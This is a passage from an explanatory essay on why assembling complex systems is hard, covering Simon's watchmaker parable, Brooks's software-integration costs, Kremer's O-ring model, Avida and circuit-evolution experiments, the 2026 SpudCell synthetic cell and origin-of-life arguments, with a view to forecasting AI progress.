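(1/qᴺ − 1) / (1 − q)

Tempus needs a run of 1,000 steps. Each attempt has about a 43 in a million chance of getting that far, and the formula gives an average of about 2.3 million steps per watch. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies: 100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself. Each needs a run of only ten steps and takes 10.57 steps on average, so he finishes a watch in about 1,170 steps. Tempus takes nearly 2,000 times as many.

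Simon put the ratio at about 4,000 because he used a rougher method. He reckoned that Tempus needs 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly and loses 20 times as much work at each interruption (100 parts against five), while Hora has to complete 111 times as many assemblies. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives about 3,600, which he rounded up. Hora does lose about five parts when a call interrupts him, but in nine attempts out of ten no call comes and he adds all ten parts. His average attempt takes about 9.6 steps, so counting only five roughly halves his work and doubles the ratio.

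Simon warned against taking his estimate seriously, since the assumptions behind it weren't realistic. The advantage also depends heavily on how often the telephone rings:

| Chance of a call at each step | Steps per watch, Tempus | Steps per watch, Hora | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,316,000 | 1,174 | 1,970 |
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 0.01% | 1,052 | 1,111 | 0.95 |

When no phone calls interrupt the work, Tempus is slightly faster, because Hora's design takes more steps, 1,110 in total. Stable subassemblies therefore matter most when steps often fail, as they tend to when people build something for the first time.

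Simon told the story to explain evolution. He argued that the time a complex form takes to evolve depends critically on how many stable intermediate forms are available. H. Jacobson's 1955 estimates of how long life would take to evolve did not allow for such forms, and they were so long that life looked improbable. Critics find the same omission in the astronomer Fred Hoyle's better-known argument. Simon suggested, more playfully, that his argument might also apply to empires. Alexander the Great built his from large political systems that already existed, and after his death it broke up into some of those systems instead of disintegrating completely. T. E. Lawrence, organising the Arab revolt against the Turks, had only separate and mutually suspicious tribes to work with.

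### When working parts interfere

Hora's finished subassemblies always fit together, but in many real projects, parts that work alone fail in combination, like the dishes that need the same oven. A system with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, since each part can pair with n − 1 others and n(n − 1) counts every pair twice. Ten parts make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950, and 1,000 make 499,500.

Suppose every part of a system works perfectly, and each pair of parts has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of conflicting. A ten-part system then has a 96% chance of being free of conflicts, but a 100-part system has only a 0.7% chance. An engineer who had built dozens of ten-part systems without much trouble would have little warning of this difference. Better parts wouldn't help her, because the parts already work perfectly.

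In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) estimated that a program costs at least three times as much to produce when it has to work as a component of a larger system as when it runs alone. He had managed the development of OS/360, an IBM operating system that was late, used more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate. A component's inputs and outputs have to follow precisely defined rules, it has to stay within its share of memory and computer time, and programmers have to test it with the other components in all expected combinations. He warned that "subtle bugs arise from unexpected interactions of debugged components". By his estimate, making a program general, well tested and documented enough for anybody to use and repair also triples the cost, so a program that meets both requirements costs nine times as much.

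These multiples are one manager's rules of thumb, but they help to explain a belief Brooks found among programmers. Newspapers occasionally reported that two people in a garage had written a program better than the work of large teams. Every programmer was ready to believe this because he knew he could write much faster than the industrial average of 1,000 statements a year. Such pairs had usually written a stand-alone program, which by Brooks's figures is about a ninth of the work. Brooks also noticed that programmers expect debugging to speed up towards the end, although the last bugs take longer to find than the first. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had made much the same complaint about machine translation.

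Hiring more people also creates more pairs. *The Mythical Man-Month* applies the same formula to workers who must each coordinate with all the others. Three workers need three times as much pairwise communication as two, and four need six times as much.

In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1987) argued that software is especially hard to scale up because no two of its parts are alike. When programmers find two similar parts, they merge them into one routine. A larger building can repeat the same beams and windows, but a larger program needs more kinds of parts, and these usually interact so that complexity grows faster than size. Many of the connections are also arbitrary because different people designed them, so a programmer can't work them out from general principles as a physicist might hope to.

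Computer hardware had done much better, with performance for the price improving a millionfold in 30 years. Brooks attributed this to computer manufacturing changing from an assembly industry to a process industry. Manufacturers had once wired components together one by one, and later learned to make whole circuits in a single process on a piece of silicon. On this account, hardware makers got most of their gains by avoiding assembly. A forecaster who had based predictions on how fast workers could wire transistors together would have been far too pessimistic about computers.

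The number of pairs is also only an upper limit on the number of pairwise conflicts, since most parts of most systems barely affect one another. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within each subsystem and only weakly between subsystems. His example was a building whose well-insulated rooms are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within each room will even out in a few hours, but differences between rooms will take days to even out. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to describe temperatures throughout the building.

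Grouping parts this way greatly reduces the work of integration. Each of Hora's 111 assemblies has 45 possible pairs. If parts and subassemblies can conflict only within the assembly they belong to, he has 4,995 pairs to check, a hundredth as many as Tempus. In the 100-part system above, grouping the parts in tens would cut the pairs from 4,950 to 495 and raise the chance of no conflicts from 0.7% to 61%.

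Simon admitted that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, though he thought such systems were common in nature. Often a system isn't nearly decomposable because its parts share a resource. An oven or a computer's memory connects every part that uses it, however carefully the designer has otherwise separated them. This suggests that a forecaster should ask what the parts have to share.

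### When one weak part spoils the rest

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because the cold at launch made one kind of them, the rubber seals known as O-rings, malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, used the accident as the model for an economic theory. In it, a firm makes its product by carrying out n tasks. A worker's quality at a task, q, is the share of the product's maximum value that remains, on average, after the worker has done it. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise ruins the product, or someone whose work always takes 5% off its value. If mistakes are independent and capital is left aside, then

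expected output = n × B × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where B is the output per worker when everyone does every task perfectly. The formula therefore also covers partial failures, such as clothes with slight flaws that sell at half price.

A firm in this model can't make up for low quality with greater numbers, so two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one. If quality halves in two tasks, output falls by 75%, no matter how well people do the others.

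The value of improving one part also depends on how good the others are. Suppose a product requires ten tasks, and the quality of one rises from 0.5 to 0.99. If the other nine are at 0.5, the product goes from 0.1% of its full value to 0.2%. If the other nine are already at 0.99, the same improvement takes it from 46% to 90%. An advance in one component can therefore look useless for years and then become valuable without any change in that component. The improvement that completes a system also tends to get more credit than equally large ones that came earlier.

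Kremer concluded that skilled workers will end up in the same firms, since a firm with nine excellent workers gains the most from an excellent tenth. He also predicted that firms with the most skilled workers will make the most complicated products. Both predictions fit what economists observe. Secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks, and rich countries tend to specialise in complicated products such as aircraft, while poor countries make simpler ones such as textiles. Kremer acknowledged that each of these facts may have other causes, so they support the model only loosely.

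He also pointed out that dividing a job more finely doesn't create new ways for it to go wrong, which helps the optimists. If we treat a waiter's work as one task, he might do it with a q of 0.97. If we treat it as three tasks (writing down orders, bringing the dishes and taking payment), each has a q of about 0.99, and the result is the same. A critic who breaks a project into 1,000 tiny steps and gives each a 95% chance of success will conclude that it is impossible, but only because he kept the same chance of failure while making the steps smaller.

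### How complex systems arise without a full design

Everything so far has assumed a builder who knows what the finished system should look like. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, examined how something with dozens of necessary parts can arise when nobody designs it. They used Avida, software in which short computer programs copy themselves, make copying errors and compete for the energy they need to run. Each population started with identical programs of 50 instructions, which could reproduce but couldn't do any logic. Only one of the 26 available instructions was a logical operation, NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise.

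Programs received extra energy for performing any of nine logic functions, and more for harder ones. The simplest doubled a program's rate of gaining energy, while the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of 32 binary digits and marks each position where they agree. It takes at least five NAND operations, plus instructions that move the data in the right order, and a program that got a single digit wrong received no extra energy for it. The shortest EQU program that Lenski and colleagues could write themselves had 19 instructions.

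EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all the simpler functions earned rewards. In 50 other populations only EQU earned a reward, and it evolved in none of them, even though they produced more variants on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). With no successes in 50 populations, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 6%, though it may not be zero. The simpler functions acted as stepping stones, which are intermediate systems that are useful or rewarded in themselves and lead to a more complex one.

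No particular simpler function had to be rewarded for EQU to evolve. Lenski and colleagues removed the reward for one or two of the simpler functions at a time, in all 36 possible ways, and ran ten populations under each. EQU evolved in 124 of the 360 populations, and at least once under every set of rewards. Proving that EQU could not evolve by one route would therefore have shown very little about whether it could evolve at all.

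They also followed one successful population step by step. Its first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the ability. The program differed from its parent by only one mutation, because nearly all of the other necessary instructions were already in place. Of the 35, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions. The mutation just before the last one had knocked out one of those simpler functions and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared as well, so the apparent setback was a necessary part of this route. An observer who tested this line of programs only for EQU would have seen no progress for 110 steps before the complete ability appeared.

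Lenski and colleagues chose a complex function, EQU, that could evolve from simpler, useful ones. One could object that this biased the experiment towards success, but they replied that evolutionary theory requires complex functions to arise in exactly this way. This is a good defence of the theory, but it doesn't show how often the abilities a forecaster cares about can be built up from simpler, useful ones. Even with every simpler function rewarded, 27 of the 50 populations failed to reach EQU in almost 16,000 generations.

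In a laboratory experiment that Lenski began in 1988, one of twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, which the species normally can't do. The Panda's Thumb's *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (2008) stresses that this depended on the population's existing genetic background rather than on several lucky mutations at once. That background probably included mutations that made no difference when they arose, so two populations could look about equally fit even though only one was close to the new ability. Lenski recalls on The LTEE, the experiment's website, that he wrongly expected little novelty because he had made the environment as simple as possible, which limited the opportunity for new functions.

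In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, Arthur and Polak (2004) ran a similar experiment on invention. Their program started with a single component, a NAND gate, and at each step wired together up to 12 existing components at random. It also had a list of needs, such as comparing or adding binary numbers. Whenever a new circuit met one of these needs better or with fewer parts than earlier circuits, the program kept it and could later use it as a single component.

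Given a short list of needs leading up to addition, the program took no more than 64,000 steps to find a circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers. More than 10^177,554 functions have that number of inputs and outputs, so a blind search would have had almost no chance. One need on the list was a full adder, which adds two digits and a digit carried over from the previous column. When Arthur and Polak removed it, the program failed to find even a two-digit adder in a million steps.

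This failure is surprising because Arthur and Polak's program gave credit for partial success. It kept circuits that met only part of a need, whereas in Avida a nearly correct EQU earned nothing. Partial credit for the two-digit adder evidently did not make up for the missing full adder. The choice of other needs also mattered, since with a broader list some runs took more than 675,000 steps to find a four-digit adder because the program spent its time on many unrelated circuits.

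Progress came in bursts. Once the program had a circuit that detects whether at least one of two inputs is 1, it soon found versions for three, four and five inputs. But this depended on the goals being regular, as a large adder is mostly a row of small ones. When Arthur and Polak set arbitrary tables of inputs and outputs as the final goals, the program often failed to reach them from the usual stepping stones. Arbitrary tables also worked less well as stepping stones. If Brooks was right that the parts of a large program hardly repeat, then adders are an unusually favourable case, and stepping stones to complex software should be harder to find.

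### What makes assembly easy

A stable subassembly protects work already done. A stepping stone is useful before the whole exists, so a builder has a reason to make it and natural selection can favor it. Both help more if the builder finds out quickly whether a step was right. Simon illustrated this with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly will need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, he can set the dials one at a time and will need only about 500.

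The clicks help so much because each one shows that a dial is set correctly and won't need to be changed. Early successes in research rarely offer that guarantee, since a method that solves the easy cases may have to be abandoned to solve the hard ones. Bar-Hillel's first-step fallacy could be described as mistaking early successes for clicks. Simon cautioned that the safe example may exaggerate the savings in evolution because it assumes that all arrangements of the parts are equally likely, whereas the watchmaker story gives a very conservative estimate.

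Feedback is most useful before a step that takes a lot of time or resources. Kremer describes how one of Rembrandt's assistants prepared a canvas and another painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the work so far was acceptable, so a bad canvas wasted little of his time. In such a process, the best workers belong at the later stages, where a mistake destroys the most work. Projects that can't test the parts together until the end lack this protection. A shuttle crew, for example, may discover a faulty seal only in flight.

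Common standards also help. Brooks credited early programming environments such as Unix with large gains in productivity because they gave programs shared file formats and simple ways to pass data to one another. This made it easy to combine programs that could always have worked together in principle. Such standards let people do part of the integration work once, instead of once for each pair of programs.

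A working design to copy can save even more. A burglar who has the combination needs to set each of the ten dials only once. Simon thought the two main sources of guidance in solving problems were feedback from trying things out and previous experience, and that reproduction was evolution's closest equivalent to previous experience. He noted that copying a cell takes exactly as much information as producing the first one did, but once a complex organism exists, it can multiply without repeating the search for that information.

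A set of instructions is more useful than an example of the finished product. The example proves that the product can be made, and taking it apart may reveal its components, but it may not show the order in which they were assembled or the conditions they needed along the way. Someone who has eaten a soufflé can probably name the ingredients, but still won't know that the cook had to keep the oven door shut.

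## How far has the attempt to build a living cell from its parts come?

Nobody has yet assembled purified molecules into a cell that sustains itself, although biologists can identify nearly all of the molecules in a bacterium and make many of them in pure form. The attempt is a good test of how hard assembly is, because many of the components already work. Its results are easy to misread because people use the phrase "creating life" for three different tasks.

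Builders of bottom-up synthetic cells put together purified, nonliving molecules, and they can use any molecule, including ones that only evolved organisms make. Genome engineers start from a living cell and alter it, so the cell's own machinery still does most of the assembly. Because origin-of-life chemists want to explain how life began, they have to use substances and conditions that could have existed on the early Earth, and the reactions have to work without anyone guiding them. Building a cell from purified bacterial enzymes would not explain where enzymes came from, and it does not require knowing how life began.

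### Miller's flask and the hopes it raised

In 1953 Stanley Miller, a student of the chemist Harold Urey at the University of Chicago, reported the best-known experiment on the origin of life. He sealed water, methane, ammonia and hydrogen in a glass apparatus to imitate the Earth's early ocean and atmosphere. He boiled the water so that vapour circulated through the gases, and passed electric sparks through the mixture for a week. He then identified several amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. In 2008, chemists reanalysed samples he had kept from a related experiment and found more than 20 amino acids.

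Amino acids are far simpler than a cell. A protein works only if its amino acids are in the right order, and cells use genes and an elaborate molecular machine, the ribosome, to put them in that order. Many chemists still expected the remaining steps to follow fairly soon. In 1965 Charles Price, then president of the American Chemical Society, proposed making the synthesis of life a national goal. Miller said in 1991 that the problem had turned out to be much harder than he and most others had envisioned.

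Miller was looking back on hopes that had already failed, so his remark is weaker evidence than a dated forecast. In August 2007, the Associated Press reported such a forecast. Experts expected someone to announce artificial life made from scratch within three to ten years, but no one did. This is only one news story, but the forecast was wrong in the "too near" direction, and several of the main components already worked when the experts made it.

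The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, uses this history as an analogy for AI. He writes that the results of seventy years have been worse than disappointing, because the more complexity scientists discover, the further away the synthesis of life appears. If estimates of the remaining work keep rising, the earlier ones were too low. But discovering more essential parts in a cell doesn't add any to it, so researchers can get closer to building one even while their estimate of the remaining work goes up.

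### Every molecule supplied, and still no cell

In a 2017 open letter that Klainerman recounts, James Tour, a chemist at Rice University, imagined giving his colleagues all the molecules they needed in the required purity, DNA and RNA in any sequence they wanted, modern laboratories and the whole scientific literature. Only the assembly would be left to do, but he claimed that they would still be no closer than before to assembling a functioning cell.

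Nobody had met this challenge in 2017, and nobody has fully met it since. But a test that a team can pass only by producing a functioning cell can't show whether anyone is getting closer, just as a test for EQU alone couldn't show how near an Avida population was to evolving it. To judge whether the goal is still "as far as ever," we have to look at what the unfinished systems can do.

Anthony Futerman, a biochemist at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, described a more specific difficulty in 2022. Reactions that work in isolation may fail when other compounds are present. In one experiment on making lipids, the fatty molecules that form cell membranes, adding another compound sharply reduced the yield. A test tube is like the dinner-party oven. All the reactions in the tube share the same temperature, acidity and raw materials, and a molecule that one reaction needs may spoil another.

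But an extra compound can also make a reaction work. For decades, chemists tried to make two of RNA's four building blocks from their obvious components, a sugar and a base, but they couldn't get the two to join. In 2009 John Sutherland, a leading origin-of-life chemist, and his colleagues Matthew Powner and Béatrice Gerland found a route that never produces the free sugar or the free base. They also found that phosphate, which enters the product only near the end, had to be in the mixture from the start because it controlled the earlier reactions.

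Sceptics reply that chemists still decided what to add and when, and nobody did that on the early Earth. Sutherland himself wrote in 2017, about demonstrating the transition from simple chemicals to a living system, "We are not yet close to achieving this end." But he was writing about the origin of life, so we can't infer much from his assessment about whether people could build a cell if they started with ribosomes and enzymes from bacteria, as Tour's imaginary team would be allowed to do.

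### Cells with a synthetic genome

Genome engineers have had the most complete successes. In 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made the entire genome of a bacterium from chemicals, about 1.1 million base pairs (the "letters" of DNA), and moved it into a cell of a related species. The new genome took control of the cell, and the cell multiplied. An earlier version had failed because one base pair was missing from an essential gene, a close parallel to Kremer's O-ring. Only the DNA was synthetic, however, and the recipient cell supplied the membrane, the ribosomes and everything else.

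The same institute then tried to find the smallest genome that could support a cell. Its researchers first designed one from what biologists knew about genes, but it did not produce a living cell. Testing genes one at a time had misled them. If two genes can do the same essential job, a cell survives losing either one, so both look dispensable, but it dies if it loses both. After several rounds of building and testing, the researchers produced JCVI-syn3.0, a cell with 473 genes, in 2016.

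They did not know what 149 of these genes did, nearly a third of the total. Zimmer and Hernandez (2026), writing in *The New York Times*, report that after another decade of work the institute's researchers still can't explain 56, so even the simplest self-sustaining cell has parts whose jobs are unknown. John Glass, who leads the team, told the newspaper that biologists have yet to identify some important jobs that all cells must carry out.

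The minimal cell grew slowly and in irregular shapes. To restore normal shape and division, researchers had to put back seven of the deleted genes together, five of which had no known function. Stripping down the genome had also cut the organism's fitness by more than half, but it regained the lost fitness after researchers let it evolve for 2,000 generations, without anyone first having to work out what was wrong. This fits Kokotajlo's point about animal breeders, with the same limitation that the organism already worked at the start.

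### Modules that work alone

People who build cells from the bottom up have the reverse problem, since they know every ingredient but have no working cell. Their most important set of parts is the PURE system, which the molecular biologist Yoshihiro Shimizu and his colleagues published in 2001. It consists of 36 purified proteins, plus ribosomes, transfer RNAs (the molecules that bring amino acids to the ribosome) and small molecules for energy and raw material. In a test tube, PURE makes the proteins that genes encode.

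A cell also has to copy its genes, and for that researchers used an enzyme from phi29, a virus that infects bacteria. PURE and the phi29 enzyme each work well alone, but they interfere with each other in the same tube. PURE needs plenty of RNA building blocks, for instance, which slow down the phi29 enzyme. According to the engineer Jonathan Calles, in *SpudCell, what is that?*, the team that later combined the two in SpudCell had to reformulate the mixture substantially. They cut the RNA building blocks, supplied more of the energy in another form and doubled the protein concentration. All of these changes were made to get working components to function together.

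The mixture also has to go inside a container, usually a liposome, which is a hollow bubble of lipids. *A synthetic cell with integrated DNA self-replication and lipid biosynthesis* (2026) describes liposomes with genes for copying their own DNA and making lipids. About 8% of the liposomes did both, and the share rose to about 30% with purer DNA. The researchers think the others failed because each liposome had closed around a slightly different sample of the mixture, and many had too little of something to support both functions. The average result in a test tube can therefore look fine even when most of the individual compartments don't work.

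Another approach is to let selection find combinations that work. Sierra Heras and Danelon (2026), in *Autocatalytic selection of gene functions in synthetic cells*, put a gene into a small piece of self-copying DNA and set up the chemistry so that the gene's product helped the DNA copy itself. Variants of the gene that worked better then left more copies. They demonstrated this for three functions, one of which has no direct role in reading or copying DNA. Their method deliberately creates a stepping stone, but so far they have used it only on single functions, not on a whole cell cycle.

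### How SpudCell works

On 1 July 2026 the University of Minnesota announced SpudCell, a synthetic cell that Kate Adamala, Aaron Engelhart and their teams had assembled from nonliving molecules. The next day they posted a preprint, which had not been peer reviewed. The university's *World's first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle* (2026) lists genome copying, feeding, growth, division and selection among its abilities. Earlier synthetic cells had some of these abilities, but none had combined so many.

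SpudCell is a liposome containing the adapted PURE mixture, the DNA-copying enzyme phi29 and a genome of about 90,000 base pairs on seven plasmids, which are small circles of DNA. By Calles' count, the genome has genes for 31 of PURE's 36 proteins, for phi29 and for alpha-hemolysin, a protein that forms pores in membranes. The university presents the genome's size as an advance on biologists' earlier estimate that a minimal cell would need 113,000 base pairs. The comparison is misleading because that estimate included genes for ribosomes and transfer RNAs, which SpudCell's genome lacks.

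A growing cell needs new membrane and new contents. The Minnesota team supplied both in feeder liposomes, smaller bubbles filled with the same kind of mixture but no genome. The feeders carry nickel-bearing lipids on their surface. SpudCell makes alpha-hemolysin with a chemical tag that sticks to nickel, so feeders that bump into the cell are caught, fuse with it and release their contents inside. Small molecules enter separately through the alpha-hemolysin pores. To confirm the fusion, the team used fluorescent labels to show that the membranes had merged. They also put a gene for a glowing protein into the feeders and saw the cells start to glow.

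Other groups had been stuck on the division step. A bacterium divides using a ring of proteins that tightens around its middle, and researchers had tried for years to rebuild such a ring. According to Zimmer and Hernandez, Adamala also began with a simplified version of the natural system but gave it up. She then came across work by the biophysicist Reinhard Lipowsky, who had shown that proteins crowding on a membrane can bend it until it splits.

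In SpudCell's version, alpha-hemolysin in the membrane carries a different tag. A linker molecule in the surrounding liquid binds to this tag, and a bulky protein called streptavidin binds to the linker. As streptavidin collects on the surface, its molecules push one another apart and bend the membrane until a daughter cell pinches off. The idea came from a published paper and is simple to describe, but getting it to work took a year of experiments.

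To test whether the cells divided, the team fastened parent cells to magnetic beads and looked for daughters floating free in the liquid. They counted the daughters by measuring how much of the genome the liquid contained. This check was sensible because liposomes can easily look as if they are dividing when they are only sticking together or falling apart.

Alpha-hemolysin therefore helps to let in small molecules, catch feeders and divide the cell. This saved the team from integrating three separate proteins, but it also ties the processes together, so changing the amount of alpha-hemolysin affects both growth and division. Growth also works against division, because fusing with feeders adds slack membrane, while the crowding proteins have to keep the membrane tightly curved.

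The team used this link for the selection experiment. They made a variant with a stronger genetic switch for alpha-hemolysin, which caught more feeders, and mixed it in equal numbers with the original. After five generations the variant made up about 60% of the population when feeders were plentiful and 70% when they were scarce, which corresponds to advantages of about 8% and 18% per generation. But the researchers had designed the variant. Adamala told Quanta Magazine, in *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides*, that the phi29 enzyme copies DNA too accurately to produce useful mutations, so SpudCell can't yet generate variants of its own.

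### What the experimenters had to do for it

In that experiment, the researchers used a filter to divide the cells over the five generations, because filtering gave more daughter cells than the genetic mechanism, protein crowding. Every 12 hours, they pushed the cells through pores two thousandths of a millimetre wide, which broke them into smaller ones, and then added new feeders. SpudCell can divide by a mechanism that its own genes help to produce, and a line of SpudCells has kept going for five generations, but these results come largely from different experiments, which the phrase "complete life cycle" can obscure.

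Even when crowding divides the cells, the linker and the streptavidin come from outside. All the lipids, energy and raw materials do too, since SpudCell has no genes for metabolism. It also can't make EF-Tu, which accounts for about half of PURE's protein by weight. Above all, it can't make ribosomes. The team gets these from *E. coli* and delivers them in the feeders. The cells stop working after five to ten generations as their ribosomes wear out.

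SpudCell also has no machinery for dividing its DNA between daughter cells. Each plasmid copy ends up in one daughter or the other by chance, and a daughter needs at least one copy of each of the seven plasmids. If the parent has three copies of each, a daughter has a one in eight chance of missing any particular plasmid and only a 39% chance of getting the full set. With ten copies of each, the chance of getting the full set is above 99%. Biologists had warned that random distribution would need many copies, perhaps tens.

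After five generations, only about 30% of SpudCells still had a complete genome. This is another conjunctive event, because a complete genome requires all seven plasmids. Calles notes that one plasmid was in only half of the cells. If losses were independent, each of the other six would have been in about 92% of cells (0.5 × 0.92⁶ is about 0.3), so checking those six individually would have revealed nothing alarming.

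Engelhart told Scientific American that the team doesn't know whether every component gets what it needs through each round of division. The contents of feeders also mix into the cell without any order. Adamala told Science News that this has to change, comparing the inside of the cell to gumbo (*No, SpudCells aren't alive*).

### What other scientists think of it

Several prominent researchers were impressed. Jack Szostak, an origin-of-life researcher at the University of Chicago who supervised Adamala's doctorate, told Quanta Magazine that he knew of no other attempt to build a cell from biological components that had got so far. Glass, from the minimal-cell project, called the combination "a staggering technical accomplishment". The systems chemist Sijbren Otto said the field had not yet made a living thing from dead components but was "definitely getting quite close". None of them was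 answering Tour, but their judgements are hard to reconcile with his claim that nobody had come any closer.

Szostak added that SpudCell doesn't make ribosomes, which limits how far it can grow and reproduce. The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch praised the work but warned against overhyping a cell that can't sustain itself. In a statement published by the Hoover Institution, the SpudCell team is similarly cautious and does not claim to have created life.

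Cees Dekker, a physicist at Delft University of Technology who also works on synthetic cells, was not convinced at all. He objects that the team gave SpudCell 36 genes but only one was active in the experiments, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *بعد نجاح تخليق خلية شبه حية... ماذا يخبئ المستقبل؟*. This is a serious criticism where integration is concerned because, if Dekker is right, the cells copied the genes for most of PURE's proteins but didn't use them, and ran instead on ready-made proteins from the experimenters. The experiments would then show that the system can copy and partly pass on 90,000 base pairs, but not that a cell can live on what they encode. Calles, whose organisation b.next develops tools for the same field, is more generous and credits SpudCell with partly regenerating its components.

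The journal *Cell* rejected the paper. One reviewer said the project was not real biology, according to a *Science* magazine report cited in ScienceAlert's *For The First Time, Scientists Say They've Built a Synthetic Cell*. This objection concerns which field the work belongs to more than whether the results are correct. At a meeting in Philadelphia in September 2026, Adamala said another journal was reviewing the paper. No independent laboratory appears to have reported making SpudCells yet.

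Replication may be slow even if the results are sound. The Minnesota team has published its protocols and materials, and Adamala can make a new batch in about a day, but she has freezers full of purified proteins and knows every step well. Some collaborators could get particular techniques to work only after flying in to watch them, so the written protocols evidently leave out some of what the team knows about assembly.

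Researchers may also be slow to agree on what would count as success. The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) found no consensus on what a synthetic cell is, and proposed a continuum instead of a single definition. Adamala thinks life itself has no clear boundary. "A living cell from scratch by 2035" is therefore a poor forecasting question. A better one is whether a cell can go through 100 generations on small molecules alone, with no ribosomes or proteins from outside.

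### Twenty-five years from parts to prototype

PURE was available in 2001, and SpudCell followed 25 years later. Adamala's own project took ten years, starting in 2016 when she opened her laboratory and set out to build a cell with a complete division cycle. Integration explains only part of this time, because for much of it researchers lacked a necessary component, a way to make a synthetic cell divide. Still, for many years they had recipes for liposomes and ways to put simple genetic molecules inside them, but struggled to combine these pieces into anything more complex.

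The Minnesota team got further partly by avoiding the hardest work. It took the copying system, PURE, and the crowding mechanism from other laboratories, and supplied from outside whatever it couldn't yet get the cell to make. It also helped that the team gave up on the natural division ring. People who assumed that a synthetic cell must divide as a bacterium does would have thought division was further off than it was, because they were considering only one of several ways it could happen. Those who expected the whole cell soon after 2001 thought it was closer than it was.

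There may be no similar shortcut for the ribosome, which has more than 50 proteins and three RNA molecules. Zimmer and Hernandez report that SpudCells can carry all the genes needed to build one, but the parts don't come together. Living bacteria assemble ribosomes all the time, so it is possible, and Asharq Al-Awsat reports that Shimizu is now testing dozens of ribosomal molecules to find conditions under which they assemble. Glass calls ribosome production and indefinite division "completely doable". Drew Endy of Stanford University helped found Biotic, a nonprofit that will coordinate the work, and expects it to spend hundreds of millions of dollars over the next decade.

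The shortcuts in the present design will also cause more problems as the cell gets more complete. Calles estimates that making ribosomes and transfer RNAs may take another 100 genes. SpudCell has about five genes on each plasmid, so at the same density it would need about 20 more plasmids, for a total of 27. If cells lost each of these as often as they now lose the average plasmid, only about 1% would have a full genome after five generations. The team plans to move the whole genome onto a single piece of DNA, which would solve this problem but make the copying harder. SpudCell's plasmids average about 13,000 base pairs, and the phi29 enzyme evolved to copy a viral genome of about 20,000.

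## What can the origin of life tell us about how hard AI is?

SpudCell's builders chose its parts, measured them out and tried again when they didn't work together. The first cell and the first mind arose without such a builder, and people cite both origins when arguing about how hard AI is. Some reason that if blind evolution produced minds, engineers who know what they want should soon manage it too. Others answer that biologists still can't make a living cell, which is far simpler than a mind. Whether either history helps forecast AI depends on what made life or minds hard to produce, and on whether AI developers face the same difficulties.

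### The tornado in the junkyard

In the early 1980s the British astronomer Fred Hoyle compared the chance origin of life to a tornado sweeping through a junkyard and assembling a Boeing 747. The comparison treats assembly as one random draw in which every part must land in place at once. Such a draw is hopeless even for something much smaller than a cell. A protein of 100 amino acids, with 20 kinds possible at each position, has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³⁰. If only one of them worked, a process that drew a new sequence at random each time would in practice never find it.

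When living things copy themselves, a useful change spreads and later changes build on it, so evolution doesn't start afresh with each attempt. Simon's burglar had the same advantage with the faulty safe, whose clicks let him set one dial at a time. Selection keeps a partly correct protein only if that protein already helps, which makes evolving one harder than opening the safe, but many different sequences can do the same job, which makes it easier. Hoyle's comparison has almost no bearing on how bacteria gave rise to whales, because it leaves out selection, the process mostly responsible.

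This argument has more force against the first thing that copied itself. Improvements can accumulate only if something inherits them, and nothing did before the first replicator. Early replicators also faced Eigen's paradox, named after the chemist Manfred Eigen. Copying a long molecule takes many steps, so even a small error rate per unit makes a perfect copy very unlikely. Long molecules therefore need error-correcting machinery, but only long molecules can carry the instructions for it.

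The biologist Stuart Kauffman suggested a way around this in 1986. He imagined a set of molecules in which each one speeds up the production of another, so that the set as a whole reproduces even though no single molecule copies itself. In mathematical models, such sets suddenly become likely once a mixture contains enough kinds of molecules. If early chemistry behaved like this, even the first step did not depend on unusual luck. But nobody has demonstrated a complete route from disordered chemistry to a cell, so Hoyle's critics can explain the later history of life much better than its beginning.

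### Two bits a year

In *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (2025), Robert Endres, a biophysicist at Imperial College London, considered how much had to come together for the first cell. He measured a cell by its algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that could reproduce it. A very simple bacterium has about 500 genes of 1,000 base pairs each, and each base pair takes two bits, so the genes come to about a million bits. He allowed between one million and 100 million bits for the structure of the proteins. The largest item by far was the timing and interaction of the cell's processes, which he put at about a billion bits, the size of the compressed code for a computer simulation of the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium*.

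He assumed that chemistry had about 500 million years to produce a cell, a round figure between two estimates from the astronomer David Kipping. A billion bits in that time is about two bits a year.

Endres estimates that the chemical mixture around a forming cell offered about 100 bits a second, more than a billion times the rate it needed. In a fairly rich solution, a sphere the size of a cell would bump into about 100 million molecules, as many as it needs, in less than 50 milliseconds. On these figures, the hard part was keeping the few useful molecules and losing the rest, so the supply of parts on the early Earth was not evidence that a cell was close to forming.

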